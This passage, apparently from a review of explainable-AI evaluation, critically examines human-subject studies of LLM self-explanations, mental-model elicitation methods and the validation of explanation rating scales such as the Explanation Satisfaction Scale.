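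The judges were crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. Chen and colleagues told them to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and use common sense for the rest, but the workers still disagreed about what an explanation implied. One explanation was that monkeys don't outlive humans because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some workers thought they could infer from this how the model would answer whether turtles outlive sharks, and others thought they couldn't.

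On yes/no questions that required general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly depend on whether the model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. It also had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found an explanation, although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not help people predict its answers more accurately.

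Chen and colleagues consider 80% precision low for questions with two possible answers, but this is hard to judge because nobody in the study predicted the models' answers without explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a well-informed person who ignored the explanations might have matched the models' answers nearly as often. Precision also comes closer to measuring whether an explanation is correct than whether the reader has understood, because the workers judged what followed from a text. Researchers have since built the test into training. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), one set of instructions tells the model that a simulator will have to predict its answer to an altered question from what it writes.

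Yes/no answers are easy to compare, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. So in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split explanations into small units of information and checked which units appeared in the new output. If the explanation is that a summary should include the key event, and the changed input is an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, the new summary should mention the ceremony. Precision is the share of units that appear.

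Human annotators found a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of news summaries, but only 0.51 to 0.59 for its explanations of medical suggestions. One new detail can completely change medical advice. For example, a model's advice to someone with chest pain during exercise might be to warm up properly, but change once they mention a new high-caffeine supplement. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that self-explanations work better for tasks that rely on a skill, like summarising, than for tasks that rely on the model's knowledge.

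Their results are weak evidence for this. They had instructed the model to explain its summaries in abstract terms and its medical advice in terms of the patient's details. Almost any decent summary includes the key event, so a reader would expect that without an explanation. The language model that split up the medical explanations made mistakes with 13 of 30. The annotators, three students for each task, checked outputs they could already see instead of predicting them.

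### Twenty-eight people and seven kinds of alteration

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison by asking people to predict a model's answers first without its self-explanations and then with them. Their 28 volunteers were students, from undergraduates to PhD candidates. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth.

In each trial, participants saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could predict GPT-4's answer to the altered question, predicted yes or no, and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The instructions stressed that they should predict what "the robot" would answer, even if they thought that answer was wrong.

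Each of the 50 original questions had seven altered versions. Language models wrote three of them freely, and the other four were controlled edits based on a theory of how people cooperate in conversation. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with 100 predictions per row in each phase.

| Altered question | Example of the change | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
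|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | free | 56 | 54 | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | free | 46 | 47 | +1 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | free | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Presupposition flip | adds an "if" that reverses an assumption | 36 | 40 | +4 |
| Contextualisation | adds a relevant fact | 76 | 82 | +6 |
| Lexical substitution | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76 | 80 | +4 |
| Scalar adjustment | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82 | 84 | +2 |
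| Overall | | 61.4 | 63.4 | +2.0 |

Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

Self-explanations did not consistently improve people's predictions in Hong and Roth's study, although the paper concludes that they do so for both people and AI judges. People's accuracy fell for one kind of alteration and stayed the same for another, and the overall gain was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If we treat the predictions as independent, a rough 95% interval for that gain runs from −3 to +7 percentage points. For contextualisation, which has the largest gain in the table, it runs from about −5 to +17. Hong and Roth call the human gains modest and uneven, and they acknowledge that the sample is too small to measure small effects well. Most of the support for their conclusion comes from the AI judges, which improved far more.

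As in Hase and Bansal's design, no group saw the questions twice without explanations, so even if the two-point gain is real, the explanations might not have caused it. Seeing the questions again could also have made people more confident, but it seems unlikely to explain a rise in confidence of more than a quarter of the scale's range. GPT-4's explanations probably made people much more confident in their predictions but little or no better at predicting.

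The participants' written reasons suggest why. Hong and Roth describe four patterns in these reasons and illustrate them with examples they selected, but they don't report how common each pattern was.

- **The explanation contains a criterion that the model applies again.** These were the cases where explanations helped. One participant read that American schools give free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch.
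- **The prediction was easy already.** When the altered question nearly repeated the original, people expected the same answer. One participant wrote that an explanation about the National Zoo and harbour seals only supported the guess they had already made.
- **The alteration changes something the explanation doesn't cover.** GPT-4 had explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The altered question changed the conditions, and the participant had no idea what GPT-4 would make of that.
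- **The explanation is persuasive but beside the point.** Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a detail that didn't affect GPT-4's answer. In one explanation, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, from which a participant inferred that it would judge police officers' work dangerous.

### Why the choice of altered inputs matters so much

Without explanations, accuracy in Hong and Roth's study ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on how they had altered the question. Adding explanations never changed accuracy by more than six points. People predicted GPT-4 well after scalar adjustments but did worse than chance after presupposition flips, so a researcher who used only one type of alteration would reach a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

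Small edits make prediction easier because they often leave the model's answer unchanged. In Hong and Roth's full set of questions, the model kept its original answer 60% to 65% of the time after a contextualisation, a lexical substitution or a scalar adjustment, so someone who always predicted no change would be right that often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for high starting scores by dividing the gain from explanations by the largest gain possible. On that measure, explanations removed a quarter of people's errors on contextualised questions (6 points out of a possible 24), but only about 5% of their errors overall.

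The questions that language models wrote freely had a different problem. The prompt left out the explanation and asked for follow-up questions whose answers someone could confidently guess from the original answer. If the prompt had worked, people wouldn't have needed the explanations. But people scored close to 50% on these questions, and the explanations didn't help either.

Presupposition flips are harder still. In one item, GPT-4 had answered that you can't replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. The altered question was whether you could if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation mentioned size and weight, which suggests that the answer would change. But it also mentioned that Oscars are awards, not targets, and that the game would damage them, which suggests that it wouldn't. Hong and Roth's instructions may have added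 to the difficulty, since they listed "opposite conditions, opposite answer" among the typical patterns participants could use.

An altered question that is too far from the original tests knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill (which weighs about a gram). The reader knows how the model compares weights, but not what weight it would give a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues, who take this example from Chen and colleagues, point out that such a question mainly tests knowledge of the world.

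For the loan officer, changing the request from $20,000 to $19,900 would be too small a change, because almost anyone would predict another refusal. Switching to a company asking for a mortgage would be too large a change, because a chart about one person's loan is irrelevant to it. A useful change alters something the explanation covers, by enough that the model might decide differently. It would also help if the model's decision changed in half the cases. Someone who always predicts the original decision would then score 50%, as would someone who always gives the true label when the model is correct in half the cases.

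No single set of changed inputs suits every purpose, though. Chen and colleagues think the people who use or develop a model should decide which changes they care about. A rejected applicant cares about changes to the loan amount and their debts. An auditor wants to know what happens if the applicant's sex or postcode changes, and a chart that helps the applicant could be useless to the auditor.

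### Newer models

GPT-4, released in 2023, was already old when Hong and Roth published their study in January 2026. Newer models might explain themselves better, but few studies have tested their explanations with people. Mayne and colleagues tested more recent models, but used AI predictors instead of people.

The closest human study seems to be *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025). It used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded whether a later sentence changed when the model wrote it again. They then showed 80 people the reasoning with four earlier sentences marked, and asked which one, if deleted, would change the later sentence. People averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached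 50%. They scored 38% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% with Qwen-3's. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence was that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct answer was a sentence in which the model wrote that it should break the problem down step by step. An earlier sentence giving the length of the sprints was an obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference.

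This is good evidence that people misjudge how one sentence of a model's reasoning leads to another, but much weaker evidence that they would mispredict its answers. Deleting the sentence about breaking the problem down changed what the model wrote next, but may not have changed its answer for the total distance James runs. The problems were school arithmetic and both models solved all of them, so a participant who could do the sums would have predicted every final answer correctly and might still have scored 29% on this test.

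## Finding out how people think a model works

A prediction score can show that a loan officer is wrong about a model, but not what she believes instead. Suppose two officers each predict 12 of 20 decisions correctly. One thinks the model refuses anyone who applies through a broker. The other knows that it refuses people with too many debts, but thinks the limit is five when it is three. The second officer only has to learn the correct limit, while the first has to learn how the model works from the beginning. To tell them apart, a researcher has to elicit their mental models, the internal pictures of the system that they use to predict and explain what it does.

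Mental models differ in depth as well as accuracy. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which cover how and why it works. An applicant with a functional model of the loan system knows that asking for less money helps. With a structural model, she also knows that the system weighs the amount against her income, so she can work out what will happen if her income falls.

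### Ways to elicit a mental model

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven methods for finding out how people think a model works. Psychologists had long used many of them to study how people understand machines.

One way to find out how people think a model works is to have them think aloud while they work on a task. This can expose a mistake that no score would identify. In *CoAX* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI model's outputs, such as whether it would label a wine as high or low quality. In one version, students saw how important each feature was to the output but not which output it made more likely. Some learned patterns in the importance scores alone. One said that if vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, the answer was type 1, without considering how much vinegar taint the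 wine had.

Thinking aloud may also change how people reason. Hoffman and colleagues cite many experiments in which people learned more when they explained things to themselves, so participants who have to talk through every prediction may understand the model better than they would have in silence. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, they treat this as a benefit and want a task that also teaches users the limits of their own understanding. This is useful in training, but it makes the task a worse measure of what people understood. Saying what is already on your mind probably changes your reasoning less than answering "why do you think that?", but researchers often want both. The simplest remedy is to measure accuracy on different people, who work silently. Hoffman and colleagues think 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for finding out how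 people think the model works.

Asking people at the end to describe the model in their own words doesn't interrupt the task, and they can mention beliefs the researcher never thought of. But they also leave things out. If an officer's description doesn't mention income, she may think the model ignores it or consider it too obvious to mention.

People can also use a rule they cannot state. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Berry and Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern. A poor description is therefore weak evidence that someone can't predict the model. It still matters if that person has to tell refused applicants why they were refused, because they can't pass on a rule they can't put into words.

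Most people find it easier to explain a past output than to describe a whole system, so the researcher picks one refusal and asks the officer why the model made it. But if the officer says the applicant had too many debts, she might think that debts always decide the outcome or only that they did here. She might also be inventing a reason to fit the refusal. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) mentions a study of software that predicted whether office workers were free to talk. The software's users often tried to fit contradictory evidence into the mental model they already had.

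Diagrams are better at showing how people think the parts of a system connect. Hoffman and colleagues break a three-sentence expert explanation of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A researcher can break down a participant's diagram in the same way and measure how much of the expert's explanation it contains. But Hoffman and colleagues also cite a study by St-Cyr and Burns in which the adequacy of people's diagrams did not match their performance on a prediction task.

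Researchers can use structured questions to ask about particular components. These can be open, such as what the main steps are or when the system might go wrong, or closed, such as which features on a list the model uses. Closed questions are quick to score and everyone answers the same ones, but the list suggests answers. An officer who had never thought about postcodes may tick "postcode" because it's there, and she can't report a belief that isn't on the list. Researchers can also plant errors in an explanation and ask people to find them, but this only tests people on those errors.

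Since every method misses something, Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one.

### Turning free answers into data

In a 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues asked 17 people why a music recommender had chosen each song it played them. To turn the answers into numbers, they wrote a list of codes, or categories for the statements people made. Three codes marked correct statements: that the recommender found the artist through listeners with similar tastes, that the song had a feature the recommender used, or that a combination of features was responsible. Two marked incorrect statements, about features it didn't use or about how it worked. Four marked gaps, such as uncertainty or a wish for more detail.

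Suppose a participant says that people with her taste play this band, that the song is loud, and that she thinks the computer liked the singer's voice. The first coder applies three codes: correct artist process, correct feature (loudness) and incorrect feature (the voice, which the recommender had no information about). The second coder applies the same three and adds "uncertain", because the participant said "I think". Kulesza and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index:

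agreement = codes that both coders applied ÷ codes that at least one coder applied

In the example, agreement is 3/4, or 75%. The real coders practised on a small portion of the transcripts and discussed their disagreements, then separately coded two complete transcripts with 83% agreement. One of them coded the rest alone. A participant's score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in the example. The score for the whole session was converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

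The 83% shows that two people applied the list in much the same way, but not that the list was good. The Jaccard index also doesn't correct for chance agreement. The subtraction is a bigger problem, because someone who makes four correct and four incorrect statements gets the same score as someone who says nothing, although the first has a detailed, half-wrong mental model and the second may have none. If the researchers published only the final scores, they would lose the details of the mental models they had elicited.

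### What a music recommender should tell its users

Kulesza and colleagues first tested whether ordinary users could form an accurate mental model of a recommender in a 2012 study. Over five days, 62 people used an internet radio service called AuPair. They could steer it, for example by telling it to prefer garage rock or never to play songs from the 1980s. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and half had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked internally, such as how it decided that two artists were similar.

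Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions about which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. They also said how many options they could rule out, and the researchers converted this number to a confidence value from 1 to 4.

score = sum over the six questions of (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) × confidence

Scores could run from −24 to +24, and people lost four times as many points for a confident mistake as for a wrong guess. People who had the longer tutorial scored higher on the first day (p = .004) and on the fifth (p < .001), and the result was nearly identical without the confidence weights. Neither group's average changed significantly between those days. The people who had learned only the controls don't seem to have worked out the rest of what the longer tutorial taught by using the service.

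The longer tutorial may have prepared people unusually well for this test. Kulesza and colleagues wrote it by describing how the recommender would respond to each thing a user could do, which is close to what participants were asked on the test. The participants whose scores improved most over the five days were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. That fits the idea that understanding helps people control a system, but people who were enjoying the station may also have paid it more attention and so learned more.

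A researcher had given that tutorial in person. In the 2013 study, the explanations came on paper with each song, and the researchers varied their soundness (how truthful each part of an explanation is) and completeness (how much of the system it covers). For example, a chart that accurately shows one of the ten factors behind a loan decision is sound but incomplete.

The recommender chose artists by finding 15 listeners with similar tastes among 200,000, and chose songs with 100 decision trees, which are flowcharts of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees. Less sound ones showed one tree that approximated all 100, and the least sound showed a single feature. The least complete explanations listed five of the similar listeners, while the most complete listed all 15 and showed how certain the recommender was and a flowchart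 of the whole process.

Three of the four best scores came from the four people who saw explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete. Kulesza and colleagues had expected that much information to overwhelm them. Participants who saw the most complete explanations, whether sound or not, mentioned features correctly 5.5 times on average and incorrectly 4.6 times, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for everyone else. Soundness showed no such benefit, and people who saw sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst mental models. Those who saw the soundest explanations also expressed about twice as many doubts and questions as the others (7.0 per person compared with 3.3), perhaps because they focused on the complicated trees.

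Each group had only four or five people, and there were no significance tests, so the conclusion that completeness matters more than soundness is little more than a hypothesis to test. The scoring also complicates it, because one of the codes for an incorrect statement covered the belief that the computer had followed a single path through a decision tree. The medium-soundness explanation showed exactly one tree, so a participant who read it carefully and believed it could lose a point for a mistake the explanation caused. This scoring favours sound explanations, which makes it more surprising that soundness alone didn't help.

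Participants' comments were more informative than their scores. All 17 participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had a complete list of what it did use. One had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer considered lyrics, then checked the list again and concluded that it probably didn't. Participants also talked far more about features than about how the recommender combined them, and one who received the fullest explanations gave loudness as the only reason a song was recommended. A designer could use these comments by, for example, stating that the system has no access to lyrics.

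### A game-playing agent with a hidden fear

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, collected both descriptions and predictions from 124 students, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. The students watched an agent that had learned a simple war game by trial and error. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

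The students were in four groups: one saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps showing which parts of the game map mattered to the agent's decisions, one saw the game with bars showing how many points of each type the agent expected from each action, and one saw both kinds of explanation. At each decision point, the students predicted the agent's attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words. Two researchers coded 20% of the descriptions with 18 codes, agreeing on more than 80%, and one of them coded the rest. Each description scored 25% for each of four basic ideas it included, with small additions for subtler points and small deductions for errors.

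Students who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = .005). Students who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also described it better than those who didn't (p = .012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = .086).

The predictions showed no such pattern. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the best group varied with the situation. On three of the decisions, the students with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none the most accurate. One student with no explanation correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while one with both tried to combine the agent's health, the enemies' health and who was friend or foe, and got it wrong. The students with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.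 Extra information also misled people on some of the moves in the noughts-and-crosses study by Hamid and colleagues.

Better descriptions could partly reflect better vocabulary. One of the basic ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 students who mentioned this had seen the reward bars. The researchers had introduced those bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so a student could earn a quarter of the marks by repeating the tutorial, and would get the same marks as a student who had worked the idea out.

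The descriptions did reveal a problem that the predictions could not. The agent's estimates included heavy penalties for attacking allies even when it was choosing between enemies, though it never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other option. It had learned these estimates while still trying random moves, some of which hit allies, and the estimates still reflected those accidents after the random moves had stopped. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia, and it amounts to a bug. Eight students described it, and all eight had seen the reward bars, which showed the expected penalties. If about half of all students saw the bars, all eight would have seen them by chance roughly once in 250 times.

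Other differences between the groups are less convincing. Ten of the 15 students who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps. Anderson and colleagues count this as a strength of the maps, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven.

### How people reason with weights and rules

Coding descriptions shows what people believe about a model, but not how they get from an explanation to an answer. Brian Lim's group at the National University of Singapore has tried to reconstruct those steps. For *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim first had 24 students think aloud while they used two kinds of explanation for the same AI model. One listed the weight to multiply each attribute's value by before adding up the results. The other was a decision tree of rules. The model classified wines by quality or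 mushrooms by edibility, but the researchers called the classes Type 1 and Type 2 so that prior knowledge wouldn't help.

Students did forward simulation and the form of counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim described, in which the students had to change one attribute themselves to flip the output. The researchers grouped what the students said into seven strategies.

| Task | Explanation | Strategy |
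|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Multiply and add roughly, skipping small contributions |
| Forward | Weights | Judge by eye which attributes are high or low and which way each one pushes |
| Forward | Rules | Follow the tree from the top, one threshold at a time |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Calculate how far one attribute must move to flip the total |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Move an influential attribute until the total feels as if it would flip |
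| Counterfactual | Rules | Push an attribute across a threshold in the tree |
| Counterfactual | Either | Repeat a change made in an earlier trial |

The researchers had partly guided these students, so they didn't report the students' accuracy. They measured accuracy in a separate study of 340 people recruited online, who did 40 trials of each task without talking. Thinking aloud therefore couldn't have changed these people's performance, but they may have used different strategies from the students who thought aloud.

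People found rules hard to remember. When they could see the tree, they predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Without it, both figures fell to 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. For wine, people working from memory predicted 72.3% of outputs correctly after learning from weights and 63.9% after learning from rules.

This doesn't mean weights are better. When people could see the explanation, they predicted the model's output for mushrooms more accurately with rules (78.7%) than with weights (65.6%), perhaps because the mushroom data fitted a tree more naturally. The low score with weights also makes it less impressive that people remembered them. Everyone found out the model's real output after each forward trial, so they could have learned a good deal from the examples, and the study had no group without explanations to measure how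 much.

People scored lower on counterfactual simulation. For wine, they flipped the output 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules; for mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the need to reason backwards, which is plausible, since several of the students who thought aloud struggled with that. But the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because someone who guesses in the forward task will be right half the time, while someone who moves a random slider by a random amount may well succeed less often.

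The explanations also only approximated the model. They matched its output in 90% of the cases shown, but a threshold in the tree could be some distance from the point where the model's output changed. The researchers had told the students in the first study to change an attribute as little as possible, and the trials in the larger study were similar. A participant could therefore understand the rule perfectly, move the slider just past the threshold and still fail.

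The larger sample also excluded 300 people, nearly as many as took part, who failed a screening test on understanding the interface and the explanations. The results therefore describe only people who can already read a table of weights or a decision tree.

To explain the pattern, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of a person doing the tasks, called CoXAM. It has three parts. A memory stores each weight or threshold as a separate item, which is easier to recall the more often and the more recently the simulated person has used it. Recalling a tree takes a chain of these items (the attribute, its threshold, which branch comes next), and one failure breaks the chain. A second part turns evidence into an answer. For someone adding up weights,

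evidence = size of the total ÷ sum of the sizes of the separate contributions

Contributions of +6, −3 and −2 give 1/11, so the simulated person is slow and often wrong. Contributions of +6, +3 and −2 give 7/11, and the answer comes quickly. The last part chooses a strategy by its value:

value = chance of a correct answer − cost of time × expected time

A person who cares a lot about saving time will consider fewer attributes or repeat an earlier change. CoXAM estimates that people repeated an earlier change in about 43% of counterfactual trials with rules, and this was the least accurate strategy.

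CoXAM's average accuracy in the forward task correlated at .91 with people's across twelve conditions, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For counterfactual simulation, the correlation was .72 and the typical error 5.5 points. CoXAM mostly fitted individual answers better than simpler substitutes did, such as a decision tree with random slips. But the researchers had tuned it to each participant's answers before testing how well it reproduced them, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Predicting the answers of new people would be a harder test. The 43% is inferred from which sliders people moved, since nobody asked the 340 participants what they were thinking. It is a good guess about how people reason, but CoXAM could only choose among strategies from 24 students.

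The group's other study, *CoAX*, suggests that the format of an explanation strongly affects which strategies people use. Students who saw unsigned importance scores used three different strategies, and some gave up and ignored the scores. When the bars also showed direction, all of the students added them up, though one simply counted which colour had more. Adding up a feature attribution is sensible, but it comes close to reading the model's output off the chart, so high accuracy in that condition wouldn't show that a student knew why alcohol mattered.

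### Letting people control the explanations

If people learn by testing their own ideas, giving them control over the explanations should improve their mental models. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 64 students, most of whom knew little or nothing about explainable AI. The students had 30 minutes to work out how a model classified data with five features, named only A to E. Three affected the outcome, and the other two affected only each other.

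All the students could choose among ten cases and request as many sets of counterfactual explanations as they liked. One group could also set sliders that made a feature more or less likely to change, or excluded it. The software set the sliders at random for a second group, and they stayed fixed for the third. Earlier comparisons had often given people with interactive explanations more information as well as more control, so Kölmel and colleagues tried to keep the information equal.

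The study measured students' mental models with structured questions about which features affected the outcome, how the model would classify new cases, and which change would flip a classification. Students with control explored about twice as much as those with fixed sliders but showed no better understanding. Their average score was 7.4 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for both the random and fixed settings. A rough 95% interval for the effect of control, compared with fixed sliders, runs from −1.2 to +0.6 points, so a large benefit is unlikely in this task. Most students did well without control, so a harder model might leave more room for a benefit.

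The groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanations either, measured on a scale adapted from Hoffman and colleagues. But students with control found the task more frustrating and rated their own understanding at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the fixed group.

Kölmel and colleagues suggest that students used the sliders to simplify the task, because the students excluded features about twice as often as the random settings did. That could be right, but a careful student might also exclude a feature to test whether it mattered, and the logs would look the same in both cases. The researchers list the lack of think-aloud data as a limitation. Having even a dozen students talk through their choices might have shown why they excluded features.

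## Asking people to rate explanations and their own understanding

The quickest way to find out whether a loan officer understands a model is to ask her. She rates the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), which measures her perceived understanding. If the researcher also asks whether the chart explaining the model was clear, detailed enough and useful, her answers measure explanation satisfaction. None of these questions has a right answer, so the researcher needs another way to find out what the ratings mean.

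Many researchers write new questions for each study. In *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of 73 papers with user studies, only 19 used an evaluation framework shared with another study in the sample. If one bank's officers rate their chart 4.1 for clarity and another bank's officers rate theirs 3.6 for usefulness, the ratings don't show which chart is better.

### How to check a rating scale

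A rating scale is a set of statements, called items, that people respond to. Researchers add up or average the responses to measure something they can't observe directly, such as satisfaction. To validate the scale, they collect evidence that the scores measure that thing and not something else.

This starts with writing the items. "The chart is clear and I trust the model" is a bad item, because an officer who finds the chart clear but distrusts the model has no good way to answer. To catch such problems, researchers ask people like the future participants to put each item in their own words. They also ask experts whether each item belongs on the scale, and often score the answers with the content validity ratio:

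content validity ratio = (experts who call the item essential − half of all experts) ÷ half of all experts

If 12 of 15 experts call an item essential, the ratio is (12 − 7.5) ÷ 7.5 = 0.6.

A scale's factor structure is the way its items group together in people's answers. Suppose a questionnaire has three items about the clarity of the chart and three about trust in the model. If it measures two things, officers who agree with one clarity item will usually agree with the other two, whatever they think about trust. If all six answers rise and fall together, the questionnaire probably measures only one thing. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people rated explanations on six qualities, and their ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about .99. The researchers kept the two measures separate, partly because earlier work treats them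 as different concepts, but with a correlation that high, the second measure added almost nothing to the first.

Reliability is consistency. If an officer rates the same chart 4 today and 2 next week, and nothing else has changed, the scale is unreliable. Researchers more often check whether the items agree with each other, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. When all items vary equally,

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

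where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Eight items with an average correlation of .4 give an alpha of .84, comfortably above the usual minimum of .7. But a high alpha doesn't show that the scale measures the right thing. Eight rewordings of "I like this chart" would have an excellent alpha and tell the bank nothing about whether its officers understand the model.

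Finally, the scores should relate to other things as the theory predicts. People should rate good explanations higher than bad ones, and a satisfaction scale shouldn't correlate so strongly with a trust scale that the two are interchangeable. If the theory is that satisfied officers learn more about the model, their satisfaction should also correlate with how well they predict its decisions.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

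The Explanation Satisfaction Scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Hoffman and his co-authors define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They searched the psychological literature for qualities that make explanations satisfying and turned them into statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. The final eight items ask whether the explanation:

- helps the user understand how the software works
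- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells the user how to use the software
- is useful to the user's goals
- shows how accurate the software is
- lets the user judge when to trust it and when not to.

Only the first item directly matches the definition. A chart could give an officer a clear sense of why the model refused an applicant and still score badly on accuracy, because it wasn't meant to show how often the model is right. Baer and colleagues dropped the items about use and accuracy from their study for a similar reason.

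The scale is easy to confuse with the Explanation Goodness Checklist, which is in the same paper and has very similar wording. The checklist has seven yes/no questions for researchers who didn't build the system and don't need to have used it. Users fill in the scale after working with the system. Usefulness to the user's goals is the only item on the scale with no counterpart on the checklist. A researcher from another lab might therefore tick every box for the bank's bar chart, while an officer who has used it for a month gives it a 2 for usefulness because it never helps her answer the questions applicants ask.

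Hoffman and colleagues checked the items by asking 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary. They counted both "essential" and "useful" in an item's favour, which is more lenient than the usual formula. Even so, the average content validity ratio ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across groups of raters, and the recommended minimum is 0.50. They dropped a ninth item, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. It was the only item where agreement meant dissatisfaction, so people who agree with everything out of politeness now get a perfect score.

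The paper reports an alpha of .86, apparently from the same 35 people. If so, it shows that experts who considered one item essential tended to consider the others essential too, but it isn't evidence that users who find an explanation clear also find it complete.

Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00 (p < .08). But the scale's eight items are worth up to 5 points each, for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. The reported p-value also doesn't match the printed F statistic of .455, which would give a p-value above .5, though .455 may be a misprint for 4.55.

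It was also an easy test, because the researchers had deliberately made the bad explanations sparse, irrelevant or partly wrong. However, one of them falsely claimed that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up where earlier hurricanes from the same place had gone. Someone who knew nothing about forecasting might find that explanation satisfying.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that their results show the scale is valid, and the 2023 journal version, *Measures for explainable AI*, again refers to their own psychometric evaluations. Baer and colleagues say the scale is widely used but not psychometrically validated. The two groups disagree partly about how much evidence counts as validation. Baer and colleagues are closer to being right on the evidence in the 2018 paper, which checked the scale's content and compared ratings of good and bad explanations, but reports no factor analysis,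 no repeat test with the same people and no correlation between the scale and any other measure.

Later studies have added some evidence, mostly about reliability. The scale's alpha seems to have been about .75 in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), and it was .91 in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*. The five adapted items that Baer and colleagues used also correlated with each other at .65 to .83, but on average across the study none correlated above .24 with how accurately people predicted the AI. These low correlations are a problem for the scale's underlying theory that satisfying explanations help people form good mental models and then perform well.

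People may also answer without thinking about the whole system. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 80 people in three groups repeatedly rated an AI diagnostic system. Those who saw explanations of its individual decisions were more satisfied than a control group, but those who only read a general explanation of the AI at the start were not. With so few people, the study could have missed a small effect of the general explanation. The researchers suggest that satisfaction ratings reflect the immediate situation. Similarly, a loan officer's rating may depend more on the last chart she saw than on what she knows about the model.

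### Scales for causability and predictability

Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020. They modelled it on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 1986 that asks how easy a product is to use. The newer scale also has ten items, and it measures how useful the explanations are and how usable the interface is. One item asks whether the explanations helped the person understand causality. Others ask whether the person could adjust the level of detail, needed help, or got the explanations quickly enough, so slow software could lower an explanation's score.

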